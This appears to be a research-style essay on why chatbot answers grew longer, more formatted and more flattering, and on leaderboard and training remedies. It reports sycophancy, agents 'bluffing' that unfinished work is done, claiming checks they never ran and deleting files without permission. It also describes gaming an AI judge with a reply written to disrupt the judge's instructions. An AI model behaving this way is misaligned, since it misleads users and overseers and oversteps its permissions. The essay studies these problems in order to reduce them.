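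Models trained to reason through problems may also have more information to present. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini used tables most, and tables are a sensible way to compare several options. Caoui found that tables helped most with practical guidance and requests for information, and could do harm in writing tasks. If developers had learned to add tables only where readers want them, more tables would mean better answers.

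This explanation works less well for the other traits. A complete answer needs more words, but it doesn't need a compliment or an emoji, and the share of answers with emojis rose from 2% to 15%. The density of bold text also rose by more than 60%, so the average answer in 2025 emphasized a larger share of its content, in addition to being longer. The extra bold text could help readers navigate a long answer, or it could mean that models had begun to emphasize too much.

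Caoui's comparison can't separate useful length from padding. Experts could test this by cutting anything that didn't help with the request from the 2024 and 2025 answers, then comparing the lengths. If the trimmed 2025 answers were still nearly twice as long, completeness would explain most of the growth.

### Feedback from companies' own users

OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed that feedback from a company's own users can favour a more sycophantic version, and Cheng and colleagues warned that users' preference for approval gives companies an incentive to train assistants to give it. Such training would produce much the same trend as a leaderboard, and in the same companies.

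Someone who presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down judges a single answer against their own expectations, while an Arena voter chooses between two answers. Chen and colleagues found that judgements of single answers become harsher over time, while choices between two answers hold steady. A company that relies on approval ratings may therefore think an unchanged assistant is getting worse and decide to change its style. On Arena, an unchanged model loses rank only when better-liked models appear.

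Users can also pull an assistant back towards an older style. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back because many users preferred its style, even though GPT-5 was more capable. People who had used GPT-4o for months complained about losing it, a reaction that leaderboards can't measure because their voters compare two unfamiliar assistants.

### Product design

Developers also choose their assistants' style and sometimes say so. OpenAI has described GPT-5.1 as warmer, publishes guidelines for its models' personality, and lets users adjust warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use. Anthropic has written that "each Claude model has a unique character", which some users value even when newer models are more capable. Such choices would explain why OpenAI's vocabulary became simpler as Anthropic's became more complex. Voters had no clear average preference between simpler and more complex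 vocabulary, so the votes gave neither company much reason to change.

Some developers work against traits that users may reward. Willison quotes a May 2026 report from Anthropic, which used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy when people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of those conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures cover a single period, so they don't show whether sycophancy was falling. But a company that tracks sycophancy can reject a model version that shows too much of it.

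Features unrelated to style can also change it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that giving a model a stored profile of the user often made it more agreeable, with a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies add memory to make answers more relevant, but it could also make an assistant more sycophantic in daily use, even if the underlying model stays the same and nobody votes for agreement. An ordinary Arena battle wouldn't reveal the change because it starts without such a profile.

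Design is hard to treat as a separate explanation because the leaderboard may influence designers' choices. An executive who asks for a friendlier assistant may be following personal taste, user surveys, a competitor or the leaderboard. A public statement that a model is warmer shows that the change was intentional, but not why the company wanted it.

### Imitation and chance

If developers mainly copied one another, their assistants should have become more alike. They did in some ways, with newer models generally writing more, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's models moved apart in vocabulary. The 25-fold range in contractions also shows that models from the same period can still write very differently. Imitation may affect a response's layout more than its wording. Timing would be a better test of imitation, because a copied trait should appear in one company's models some months before it appears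 in others'. Caoui's two periods are too far apart to show who changed first.

Chance could reasonably explain some of the smaller differences. If positive tone were equally likely to rise or fall at each of four developers, it would rise at three or more of them 31% of the time, so the tone trend could be partly random drift. Drift is a less likely explanation for length and formatting, which increased greatly across dozens of new models, although models from the same developer have too much in common to count as independent cases. Drift also doesn't explain why so many traits moved in the direction voters liked.

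### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Leaderboard votes and companies' own feedback explain the evidence so far about equally well. None of these studies follows the same traits, on the same prompts, through every generation from 2023 to late 2026. Many old models are still available, so researchers could give them all the same requests and measure length, formatting and praise by developer and release date. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) provides software for measuring such personality traits. With enough release dates, the results would show whether a trait spread from one company to the next, and whether its growth slowed after style control began.

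A second comparison would be between versions of a model that developers offer at the same time. Software companies send requests to a model from their own programs through an API, while the public uses a chat app with its own instructions and features. Caoui's data include dated API versions of GPT-4o as well as the version that OpenAI served in ChatGPT. If the chat version had become more flattering while the API versions stayed plain, feedback or design in the chat product would be the likelier cause. A change in both would suggest a shared cause, such as common training data or a response to Arena.

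Comparisons of style across generations need care because a model's style also depends on its settings. In Scale AI's data, o3 often answered in plain text, but on Arena it often used tables. Unless researchers record the instructions each service adds, they could mistake the effect of a formatting setting for a change in the model.

Even with a complete record of styles, it would be hard to tell whether the leaderboard or in-house feedback caused the changes at companies that use both. Researchers would need to know which data and scores each company relied on for each release. Without that information, they could look for traits that Arena's voters like but a company's own users don't. If such a trait spread mainly at companies that tested heavily on Arena, the leaderboard would be the better explanation. Emojis might be a candidate because opinion about them is so divided, but companies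 have not published how their own users react to them.

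## Changing the leaderboard

The people who run a leaderboard can change how much future models gain from style, whatever share of past changes in style came from votes. They can adjust the scores, add automatic judges, collect other kinds of evidence or restrict how developers test.

### Adjusted scores

By August 2025, Arena had made style control the default for ordinary chat, so the headline scores that developers quoted were now adjusted for length and formatting.

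With the adjustment, extra text raises a model's score only if it wins more votes than text of that length usually does. By LMSYS's 2024 estimate, a model loses about 43 points if its answers are nearly twice as long as its rivals'. Suppose a developer lengthens its model's answers by that much. If the new material is useful and wins enough votes to add 60 points before the adjustment, the model still gains 17. If it is padding that adds only 10, the model loses 33, which the developer could recover by cutting the padding.

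That gives developers a better incentive than the raw ranking does, but there is little evidence on whether they responded to it. Caoui's record of answers getting longer ends in July 2025, and the few models researchers have measured since then include both terse and long-winded ones.

The same arithmetic shows how style control can penalise real quality. In the example, voters thought the useful material was worth 60 points, but the adjusted ranking gives it only 17. Adjusting the French votes for style moved the ranking slightly further from independent benchmarks, which is some reason to worry about this.

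Style control also doesn't adjust for traits it doesn't measure. Once length and formatting affect the ranking less, other traits that please voters affect it relatively more, such as a cheerful tone or the varied vocabulary that French voters seemed to like. An operator can keep adding traits to the regression, but each one again raises the question of whether the trait is part of an answer's quality. Varied vocabulary may come from using the right technical terms, in which case adjusting for it would penalise precision.

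A coefficient that suits one kind of request may not suit another. After noticing that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, Arena returned its search leaderboard to unadjusted scores on August 26, 2025, while it studied the effects. A search answer may be longer because it reports more sources. Even within chat, a single average coefficient fits badly, because the French voters' response to length and bold text varied with the kind of answer.

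SciArena avoids some of this by rewriting every answer into a standard layout before anyone votes. Formatting then can't influence the vote, so nobody has to estimate its effect. But voters are judging answers in a layout that no product shows its users, and developers gain nothing by laying out answers well. Rewriting also can't equalise length without changing the content.

Publishing both raw and style-adjusted ranks seems better than publishing only one. The raw rank reflects what people picked, and the adjusted rank estimates what they would have picked if the answers had looked alike. A large gap between the two shows that a model's standing depends on its style. Compar:IA's public leaderboard has a switch that turns the adjustment on.

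The drawback is that developers will quote whichever result is better, as Meta did when it advertised the experimental Maverick's raw score. This would be easier to notice if the leaderboard showed both results side by side in one table, with the average length of each model's answers, instead of using a switch that most readers never touch. Arena has also released its ranking code as open source, along with some of its vote data, so outsiders can check its choices by seeing how the order changes under a different adjustment.

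### Automatic judges

An operator can also replace the voters with an AI model, which is cheaper and faster. Developers then need high ratings from the model instead of the public. *AlpacaEval*, a widely used benchmark of this kind, illustrated the effect in 2024.

AlpacaEval had each model answer 805 fixed instructions. GPT-4 Turbo then compared every answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the tested model's score was its win rate. The AI judge preferred longer answers, but the benchmark's developers hadn't corrected for this because people in their data showed a similar preference. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that model builders could exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

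Their correction resembles style control. They fitted this equation to the judge's choices:

chance of winning = logistic(θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(d) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The θ terms are the strengths of the model (m) and the baseline (b), and d is the difference in length between their answers, in standard deviations. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function flattens out, so a gap of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a gap of two as only 0.96. After fitting the equation, the researchers set d to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how the model would have done if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

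The correction was tested on models that were asked to be as concise as possible, given no special instruction, or asked for as much detail as possible.

| Win rate and instruction | GPT-4 Turbo | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, concise | 22.9% | 13.7% | 9.4% | 9.2% |
| Raw, standard | 50.0% | 18.3% | 15.8% | 15.7% |
| Raw, detailed | 64.3% | 24.6% | 23.2% | 24.4% |
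| Length-controlled, concise | 41.9% | 23.0% | 21.6% | 18.2% |
| Length-controlled, standard | 50.0% | 23.7% | 30.2% | 25.3% |
| Length-controlled, detailed | 51.6% | 23.2% | 33.8% | 30.3% |

Claude 2.1 overtook the standard versions of GPT-4 and Mixtral on the raw score when its prompt included one added sentence asking for detail. The correction removed most of the gain from asking for detail for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly all of it for Mixtral. Claude still gained five points after the correction, either because some bias remained or because the detailed answers were better.

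Correcting for length also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07). Arena's scores were still unadjusted then, so GPT-4 Turbo's judgments had apparently favoured length more than people's did. The largest falls in rank were among preference-tuned open models. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the bias. It may also reflect their training data, since open developers often used preferences labelled by GPT-4, which would have trained the same preference for length into their models even if nobody was trying to improve their leaderboard rank.

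A developer could also game a length correction by cutting an answer short whenever its model was likely to lose, so that the regression would attribute the loss to length. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues limited how much of any one model's results could be attributed to length.

Arena's formula has a similar weakness in principle. If a model writes 20 tokens and its rival writes 500, the relative difference is −0.92, or about three units if one unit is 0.3. If the two models are equally strong, style control gives the shorter answer only a 32% chance of winning. A loss lowers a model's score in proportion to its predicted chance of winning, so this loss would lower the score by about a third less than a loss at equal length.

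Correcting for length also did not prevent other ways of fooling the judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a "model" that ignored the question and always gave the same reply, written to disrupt the judge's instructions about which answer was which. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, though a human voter would have rejected it immediately. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) describes two further sources of bias in such benchmarks: the template for the judge's instructions on how to decide, and the judge's unstated preferences.

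In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, an automatic stopgap that ranks a new model in under an hour using a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes. The new model answers prompts from real battles, and the reward model scores its answers and those of its rivals. Arena turns the difference between the scores into a fractional vote, which it combines with people's votes on other models. It labels the resulting scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted.

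Arena trained a version of AutoEval on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released afterwards. Its ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the live one. When two models differed by more than 10 points, it picked the better one over 90% of the time. The text reward model also predicted people's votes 8% to 10% more accurately than general-purpose AI judges. Arena found that these judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

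These results show that AutoEval reproduces Arena's ranking, including any preference voters have for style, but not how accurate it would remain if developers trained against it. Other reward models have given high scores to padding and jargon that people dislike, and an assistant trained to score well on AutoEval might exploit similar flaws. Arena suggests using it to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool. That would make testing variants much cheaper, and a developer that compares 500 variants instead of ten can select more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly.

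*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a statistical safeguard against an AI judge's errors. The basic idea is to have people vote on a sample of the battles the AI has judged, then use the difference between their votes and the AI's to correct its overall result. Suppose an AI judge prefers a model in 60% of 10,000 battles. On a sample of 500, the AI prefers it 61% of the time and people 55%. Subtracting the six-point difference from 60% gives an estimate of 54%. In experiments with GPT-4, such methods increased the effective number of human votes by up to 50%. They can correct for a preference that only the judge has, but not for one that people share.

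### Harder prompts and longer conversations

An operator can also change which requests count. LMSYS (2024) built a program that sorted 200,000 Arena prompts into more than 4,000 topics and picked out the high-quality ones. Arena's resulting "Hard" category covers about a third of all prompts. In November 2025, Arena added a stricter category, Arena Expert, which covers 5.5% of prompts, chosen for how specific they are and how much reasoning they need. It also introduced eight rankings by occupation, including law and medicine.

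Arena reports that expert prompts separate models more sharply. A specific request gives voters more to check, so a confident but wrong answer should do worse than it would on a vague one. But the person voting on a difficult prompt may not be an expert, and even experts can be swayed by length, as the practising lawyers in *JudgmentBench* may have been. A ranking based on these prompts could therefore reward dense, technical answers that look expert. Its margins of error are also roughly four times as wide, because it uses only about one vote in 18.

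Another response to confident errors is to check the facts. In July 2026 Arena launched a ranking that combines votes with labels for factual accuracy, giving accuracy a weight of 25% by default. By then Arena had labelled over two million claims, including more than 1.3 million from about 130,000 text battles. The company says a model must be both accurate and helpful to top this ranking.

If a leaderboard ranked models by factual errors, the effect on style would depend on how it counted them. Counting false claims would discourage long answers, because every extra claim is another chance to be wrong. Counting the share of claims that are true would encourage a model to surround a doubtful claim with safe ones. Neither method would penalize flattery such as "great question", because it isn't a checkable claim.

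Arena has also begun to count votes cast in the middle of a conversation. It inserts battles into one-model chats, and the requests in these battles are longer and harder than usual, with more coding and more instructions to follow. The voters know what they want to achieve and have already seen one model's attempts. If they behave like the French voters, whose choices depended much less on bold text after the first exchange, their votes should weaken the reward for formatting.

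However, these voters favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns, perhaps because the new answer matched what came before. Arena's correction removes that advantage for the company, but a rival that imitates its style could still benefit. An assistant that writes very differently from the market leader would often look out of place.

### What people do with an agent

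In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI agents without using votes between answers. Agents carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The site assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens. A model's score on each measure is its average result minus the average for all the models. Since the assignment is random, a model can't score higher just because it attracts easier tasks or kinder users.

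Arena began with five measures, which it calls signals. Each could encourage a different habit.

| Signal | How Arena scored it in June 2026 | Habit it might reward |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | Announcing convincingly that the work is finished |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints | Cheerful progress reports that invite thanks |
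| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's response to a correction | Giving in when the user is wrong |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needs after one fails | Following a failure with an easy command |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | Avoiding unfamiliar tools |

Flattery could help with the first two, but only if the user is satisfied with the work. Someone who asked for a working program will usually complain if it crashes, however politely the agent presents it. The danger is greater when faults are hard to see. Arena found that agents sometimes left part of a job undone and presented it as complete, which it calls bluffing. If the user doesn't notice, the agent gets approval and perhaps praise.

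Arena also describes "bluster", in which an agent sounds firm when it disagrees with a user but backs down under pressure. The steerability signal does little to discourage this, because an agent that drops a correct objection may leave the user satisfied.

Arena has already had to fix two of the signals. The original steerability score measured only what happened after a correction, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, while one that got everything right earned no credit. Since September 30, 2026, the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge. The bash score also excluded sessions without errors, and it counted any successful command after a failure as a recovery, even an unrelated one. On October 12, Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command. A developer could lower that number by having its agent run many trivial commands that are bound to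 succeed.

The choice of signals can matter as much as their definitions. On November 22, 2026, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked coding agents by a combination of task completion, users' praise versus complaints, steerability and bash reliability. Claude Fable 5.2 led by 107 points, but it was second on task completion, where the top three models were within 12 points of one another, so most of its lead must have come from the other signals. It may well be a better agent to work with, but an index that includes users' praise gives developers some reason to seek praise.

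The Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, measures how often agents fail in ways that users might not notice or might forgive, such as acting without permission, making false attributions, or claiming to have finished work they haven't done. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions and found that newer generations generally did better, though even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

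Such an index gives developers a reason to prevent bluffing, which user approval alone may reward. It could also produce agents that ask permission for every small step or describe their work too vaguely to be proved wrong. Some users would find these new habits of style as tiresome as flattery. A ranking that counts both completed tasks and failures can discourage these habits, because an agent that keeps stopping to ask will finish less. The index and the ranking both apply to agents carrying out tasks, so they have little bearing on an assistant that only answers questions.

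### Limits on private testing

The main complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion* was that developers could test several unreleased variants on Arena. In September 2025 Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for models that developers had tested anonymously before release. Arena removes the tag once a model has received enough new votes after its public release. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the tag in the November 2026 coding ranking.

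The tag gives readers a reason to wait for new votes, which will remove any part of a variant's lead that came from chance. But the tag doesn't weaken selection for style, because the new voters will probably like a winning style as much as the test voters did.

Limiting the number of variants a developer can test would reduce both the real appeal and the luck in the winner's lead. In the earlier example of ten variants, the winner's expected lead was 27.5 points of real appeal and 6.9 of luck. With three variants, these fall to about 15.1 and 3.8. If style still accounted for 36% of the real part, its contribution would drop from about 10 points to about 5. Differences in substance would also contribute less, so users would lose some of the benefit of testing. A developer could also get around the limit by testing variants on paid raters, its own users or a reward model trained on public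 votes.

Disclosure might be more useful than a limit. If Arena published the scores of rejected variants after a release, along with the average length, formatting and tone of their answers, outsiders could see whether the chosen variants were wordier or more flattering than the rejected ones. This would give people outside the companies direct evidence on selection, which they now lack.

Developers would probably object, since the results could reveal unreleased work. Arena also depends on developers for income, and those who disliked its disclosure rules could take some of their business to a competitor. An operator with other funding, such as the French government, could impose strict rules more easily.

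### A trial of presentation

Most of these remedies depend on knowing how much presentation itself affects votes. Style coefficients can't isolate this effect, because a well-formatted answer may also be a better one. An operator could measure it by assigning layouts at random, as Agent Arena already does with models.

The trial would use ordinary battles in which both answers contain bold text, headings or lists. In each battle, software would pick one answer at random and show it in plain paragraphs with the same words, leaving the other as the model wrote it. The voter would choose as usual. If formatting had no effect, the formatted answer would win half the time, because each model's answer is equally likely to be the formatted one. Any reliable departure from half would be due to the formatting.

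For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of battles needed is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

where d is the smallest departure from 50% worth detecting. For a win rate of 52%, d is 0.02 and the answer is 4,900 battles. If a third of votes were ties or rejected both answers, the trial would need about 7,350. Arena's text ranking has collected roughly 7,000 votes a day on average since 2023, so even if only a fraction of battles were suitable, the trial could be over within weeks. Detecting a win rate of 51% would take four times as many battles. Separate results for ten kinds of task would take ten times as many, and the analysis would have to allow for people who vote more than once.

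The vote would show whether people like formatting, but not whether it helps them. A second trial could test this in ordinary chats with one model, again showing some people the formatted version and others the plain one. It would measure how often people complained or asked for another explanation in their next message. If this normally happened in 10% of chats, detecting a fall to 9% would take about 13,500 chats in each group.

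If formatting won votes and also reduced confusion, an operator could justifiably leave its effect in the score. If it won votes without helping anyone, the operator could subtract the effect the trial measured, instead of relying on a coefficient that may also reflect better content. The results might differ by task. For example, headings might help in a long explanation but do nothing for a two-line reply.

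Length is harder to test this way because software can't shorten an answer without changing its content. But it could show the opening and hide the rest behind a button. If partly hidden answers won as often as full ones and few people expanded them, much of the extra text would have little effect on votes and be of little use to readers.

A smaller problem is that bullet points are often fragments, which read badly when software joins them into a paragraph. The plain version would then lose partly because its prose is choppy, and the trial would overstate the appeal of lists. Bold text and headings are easier to remove cleanly, so an operator could begin with those.

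## Changing the training and the release decision

Developers control style more directly than a leaderboard does. They set the training reward, specify how a model should behave, decide which version to release and can let users adjust its style. Changes they make can also counter pressure from their own users, which no change to Arena would affect.

### Penalising length

The simplest remedy subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token:

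adjusted reward = reward − α × length

In the earlier example of preference tuning, the reward model gave a reward of 0.001 per token, and the average answer grew from 400 to 500 tokens. Setting α to 0.001 would cancel that reward and keep the average at 400. Setting it to 0.002 would cut the average to 300, whether or not the lost text was useful.

Suppose an assistant can answer the question about freezing cooked rice in three ways:

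| Answer | Tokens | Reward | With a penalty of 0.005 per token | With a penalty of 0.03 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 10 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| "Yes", with advice on cooling and reheating | 40 | 1.6 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| The same advice with padding | 140 | 1.9 | 1.20 | −2.30 |

With no penalty, the padded answer scores highest. With the smaller penalty, the answer with the advice and no padding scores highest. With the larger one, the top score goes to a bare "yes", which leaves out the advice that prevents food poisoning.

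The right penalty depends on the question. Here the advice adds 0.02 to the reward per token and the padding adds 0.003, so any penalty between those figures removes the padding and keeps the advice. But in an explanation of a tax form, necessary steps might also add only 0.003 per token. A penalty high enough to remove the padding about rice would remove those steps too.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, added a length penalty to a method that trains an assistant directly on pairs of answers. For each pair, training tries to reduce

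loss = −ln σ(m + α × (winner's length − loser's length))

Here σ is the logistic function, and m measures how far training has shifted the assistant towards the winner and away from the loser. When training starts, m is zero, so with α at 0.01 a pair has a weight of 0.27 if the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The assistant therefore learns most from pairs where people preferred the shorter answer.

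In one of the datasets Park and colleagues used, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Despite this small difference, ordinary training produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. Training with the length penalty kept length close to the starting model's. A developer could also limit length by raising β, but that holds back every other change too. Among models with equally long answers, those trained with the penalty had win rates up to about 20% higher, with GPT-4 as the judge. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another change to the same training method, which shortened answers by 10% to 40% and also improved performance.

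### Separating length from quality

A reward model can also learn to score length separately. In *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), it gives each answer a quality score, Q, and a length score, L. The sum of the two has to predict people's choices, and training also tries to reduce

|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

This is lowest, at −1, when Q is unrelated to length and L follows length perfectly. The developer then discards L and trains the assistant on Q alone.

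The researchers tested this on pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer 66% of the time. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting people's choices dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The new reward model still did worse than guessing when people had preferred the shorter answer, identifying it 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3%. Eight students compared assistants whose answers were about equally long and preferred those trained with *ODIN* to those trained with a simple length penalty.

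By 2026, some reward models were biased against verbose answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise or verbose. An older model favoured verbose answers. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that preference, picked the correct answer less often when it was verbose.

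Fein and colleagues corrected both faults by editing the reward model's activations. They averaged the activations separately for verbose and concise answers, took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents verbosity, and removed that component before the model computed a score. When the reward models then chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The correction takes little compute because it needs no retraining.

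### Scaling the reward instead

A subtracted penalty has another weakness, because an assistant can gain reward by being brief even when its answer is worthless. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, divide the reward instead:

adjusted reward = reward / (1 + α × length / average length)

The average covers several answers the model writes to the same prompt, so answers to a hard question can still be long. The original reward lies between 0 and 1, and Li and colleagues set α to 0.33. Doubling the length of an average-length answer then lowers its adjusted reward by 0.135 if its original reward was 0.9, but by only 0.015 if it was 0.1, so shortening a bad answer raises its reward very little.

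They tested the method on Qwen3-8B, an open model, with prompts from Arena's published votes. Ordinary training raised the model's ArenaHard score from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled its average answer from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The new method raised the score to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. The scores came from an AI judge, and such judges tend to favour longer answers, so the shorter answers probably scored higher because of their content. When the researchers raised α to 1, answers became much shorter but were little better than the untrained model's.

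At least for this model and judge, the extra 1,165 tokens weren't needed to win, which is encouraging for developers who want a high rank without wordy answers.

### When fixing length damages something else

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that a length penalty can make an assistant overconfident. They tuned a small Llama model with no penalty and with two levels of penalty, repeating each condition four times. Compared with no penalty, the higher penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens on average, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. That confidence also predicted less reliably whether its answers were correct. A multiple-choice test showed no change, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would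 have concluded that the penalty worked.

Tuning without the penalty caused none of this damage. A likely explanation is that the penalty discourages caveats because they add words, and reward models already score them lower. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt.

Shorter answers may also be more agreeable. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the post. This makes sense, since explaining an objection usually takes more words than agreeing. In the tuning experiment, however, the penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy.

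Formatting needs similar care, because when Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models against structure, the models matched people's choices slightly less well. A developer has more reason to discourage structure in two-line replies than in all replies.

### Training against sycophancy

The most direct remedy for sycophancy is to subtract just enough reward from sycophantic answers to cancel their advantage. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that keeps tuning from making a model more sycophantic. In the earlier example, a reward gap of 0.2 raised the share of answers that open with a compliment from 10% to 45%. Subtracting 0.2 from the reward of those answers would keep the share at 10%. Prompts where compliments don't earn a higher reward would need no correction.

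This requires a reliable way to detect unwanted agreement during training, which is much harder than counting tokens. Training should not penalize an assistant for agreeing with a user who is right. The method also preserves any sycophancy the model already had. Since most of that sycophancy can predate preference tuning, Yang and colleagues recommend starting earlier, when choosing data for pretraining and instruction training.

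Reward models are hard to correct. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a single direction from the models' activations had worked for length bias, but it couldn't reduce this one without also making the models less likely to favour agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems.

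Another approach is to compare what a model says with and without social pressure. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, wrote pairs of passages that supported opposite answers to a question. They recorded a model's answer to each passage, then had a user with claimed authority insist on one side. The training reward had five parts, covering whether the model:

- resisted the pressure;
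- followed the evidence in the passage;
- took the position that the evidence supported;
- avoided vague or automatic agreement;
- was factually correct, in mathematics and physics.

Mohsin and colleagues' training reduced sycophancy in all five models they tried. It also helped with kinds of pressure that the training hadn't included, lowering one measure by up to 17 percentage points when the user hinted at a wrong answer. Without safeguards, a model learned to give short, evasive replies, averaging under 60 tokens. They prevented this by first training on good answers and using a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. Most of the reward depends on the answers the model gives without pressure, so the method could also teach a model to defend its mistakes.

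*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses no human labels. It has the model answer a question many times and scores the responses against one another with an adaptation of the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule meant to reward honest answers. The benefit seems to come from rewarding rarer answers more. That can help when a model's usual response is to agree, but a rare answer isn't necessarily true, and the method needs considerably more computing power than the alternatives.

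### Writing down the intended style

A developer must decide what the right style is before a reward can favour it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the model can adjust its tone and style to the context, but should change its approach to truthfulness and objectivity only when a user or developer explicitly asks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Don't be sycophantic" among the February 2025 rules in this stricter class. The model might therefore answer a user who seems upset more gently, but it should not judge a bad plan more favourably.

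OpenAI says in a summary that the default manner is "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and that formatting should serve clarity, whether that means bullet points or a short piece of code. It also says it doesn't intend to optimise answers for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit the user. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic likewise tells them to avoid sycophancy, which it treats as a matter of users' wellbeing.

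Written rules don't guarantee compliance. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy was already in force when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests that cover as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. It reported broad improvement across its models, but acknowledged that the tests put older models at a slight disadvantage because they use recent rules. It also said its models don't yet follow the document fully, partly because the document describes behaviour up to three months ahead of current training. Naveed and Fain found biased feedback in the default GPT-5.4-mini, which supports OpenAI's statement that its models don't fully comply.

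### Checks before launch

OpenAI already had many tests in April 2025. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, estimated that the company had hundreds of signals to check before a release. OpenAI needed a measure of sycophancy, not more tests of the same kind, and a rule that a bad sycophancy result could stop a launch even if the other results were good.

OpenAI has since promised such a rule, and its evaluations now include specific tests of sycophancy, personality and style. In its first account of the withdrawal, it also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback.

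Long-term satisfaction is probably a better guide than a quick thumbs-up, but it may not be enough. A developer that optimised for the ratings in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial would still have chosen the affirming assistant. Launch tests need to measure outcomes that users don't rate, such as whether the assistant told them about a serious flaw in their plan.

A single sycophancy score could also mislead developers. If it averaged the two trends that Queen and Zou found, improvement in defending facts could hide worse feedback on essays. Setting a separate limit for each behavior would prevent that.

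### Protests over a withdrawn model

Developers who make an assistant less warm may face protests from the people who liked it, as OpenAI did when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.

These users may have known what they wanted. They had months of experience with GPT-4o, far more than anyone gets from a battle on Arena, and OpenAI had already withdrawn the model's most flattering version. Warmth also differs from flattery. Someone who uses an assistant to practise a language or talk through a hard day might reasonably prefer a warm one to one that is better at mathematics.

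They may instead have grown attached to an assistant that approved of them. If they responded to approval as people did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, they would sincerely miss the assistant even if it had given them bad advice.

Both may be true of different people, and some may simply have disliked having to adjust to a new model. We can't tell from the protests how common each reaction was, because satisfied users had little reason to speak up. In a blind trial, researchers could give former GPT-4o users two new, equally warm versions of an assistant, only one of which readily agreed with their mistakes. If they liked both about equally, they had probably missed the warmth. If they consistently preferred the agreeable one, the second reading would be more convincing. Researchers could also switch a group used to GPT-5 to GPT-4o, to measure how much people dislike any change.

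OpenAI's decision to restore the model shows that withdrawing a style can provoke a damaging reaction from users, even when the replacement scores better on tests. A developer that expects such a reaction may keep a popular style in its next model, regardless of leaderboard results.

### Letting users choose

Personality settings let developers avoid choosing one style for everyone. OpenAI promised to expand its settings after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. They suit traits on which people disagree, such as emoji use, because each user can choose.

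Style settings reduce the competition to find a single winning style but don't end it. Many people will probably never change the default. Arena's voters also compare models without applying their own settings, so a developer that wants a high rank still has a reason to choose a default that wins votes.

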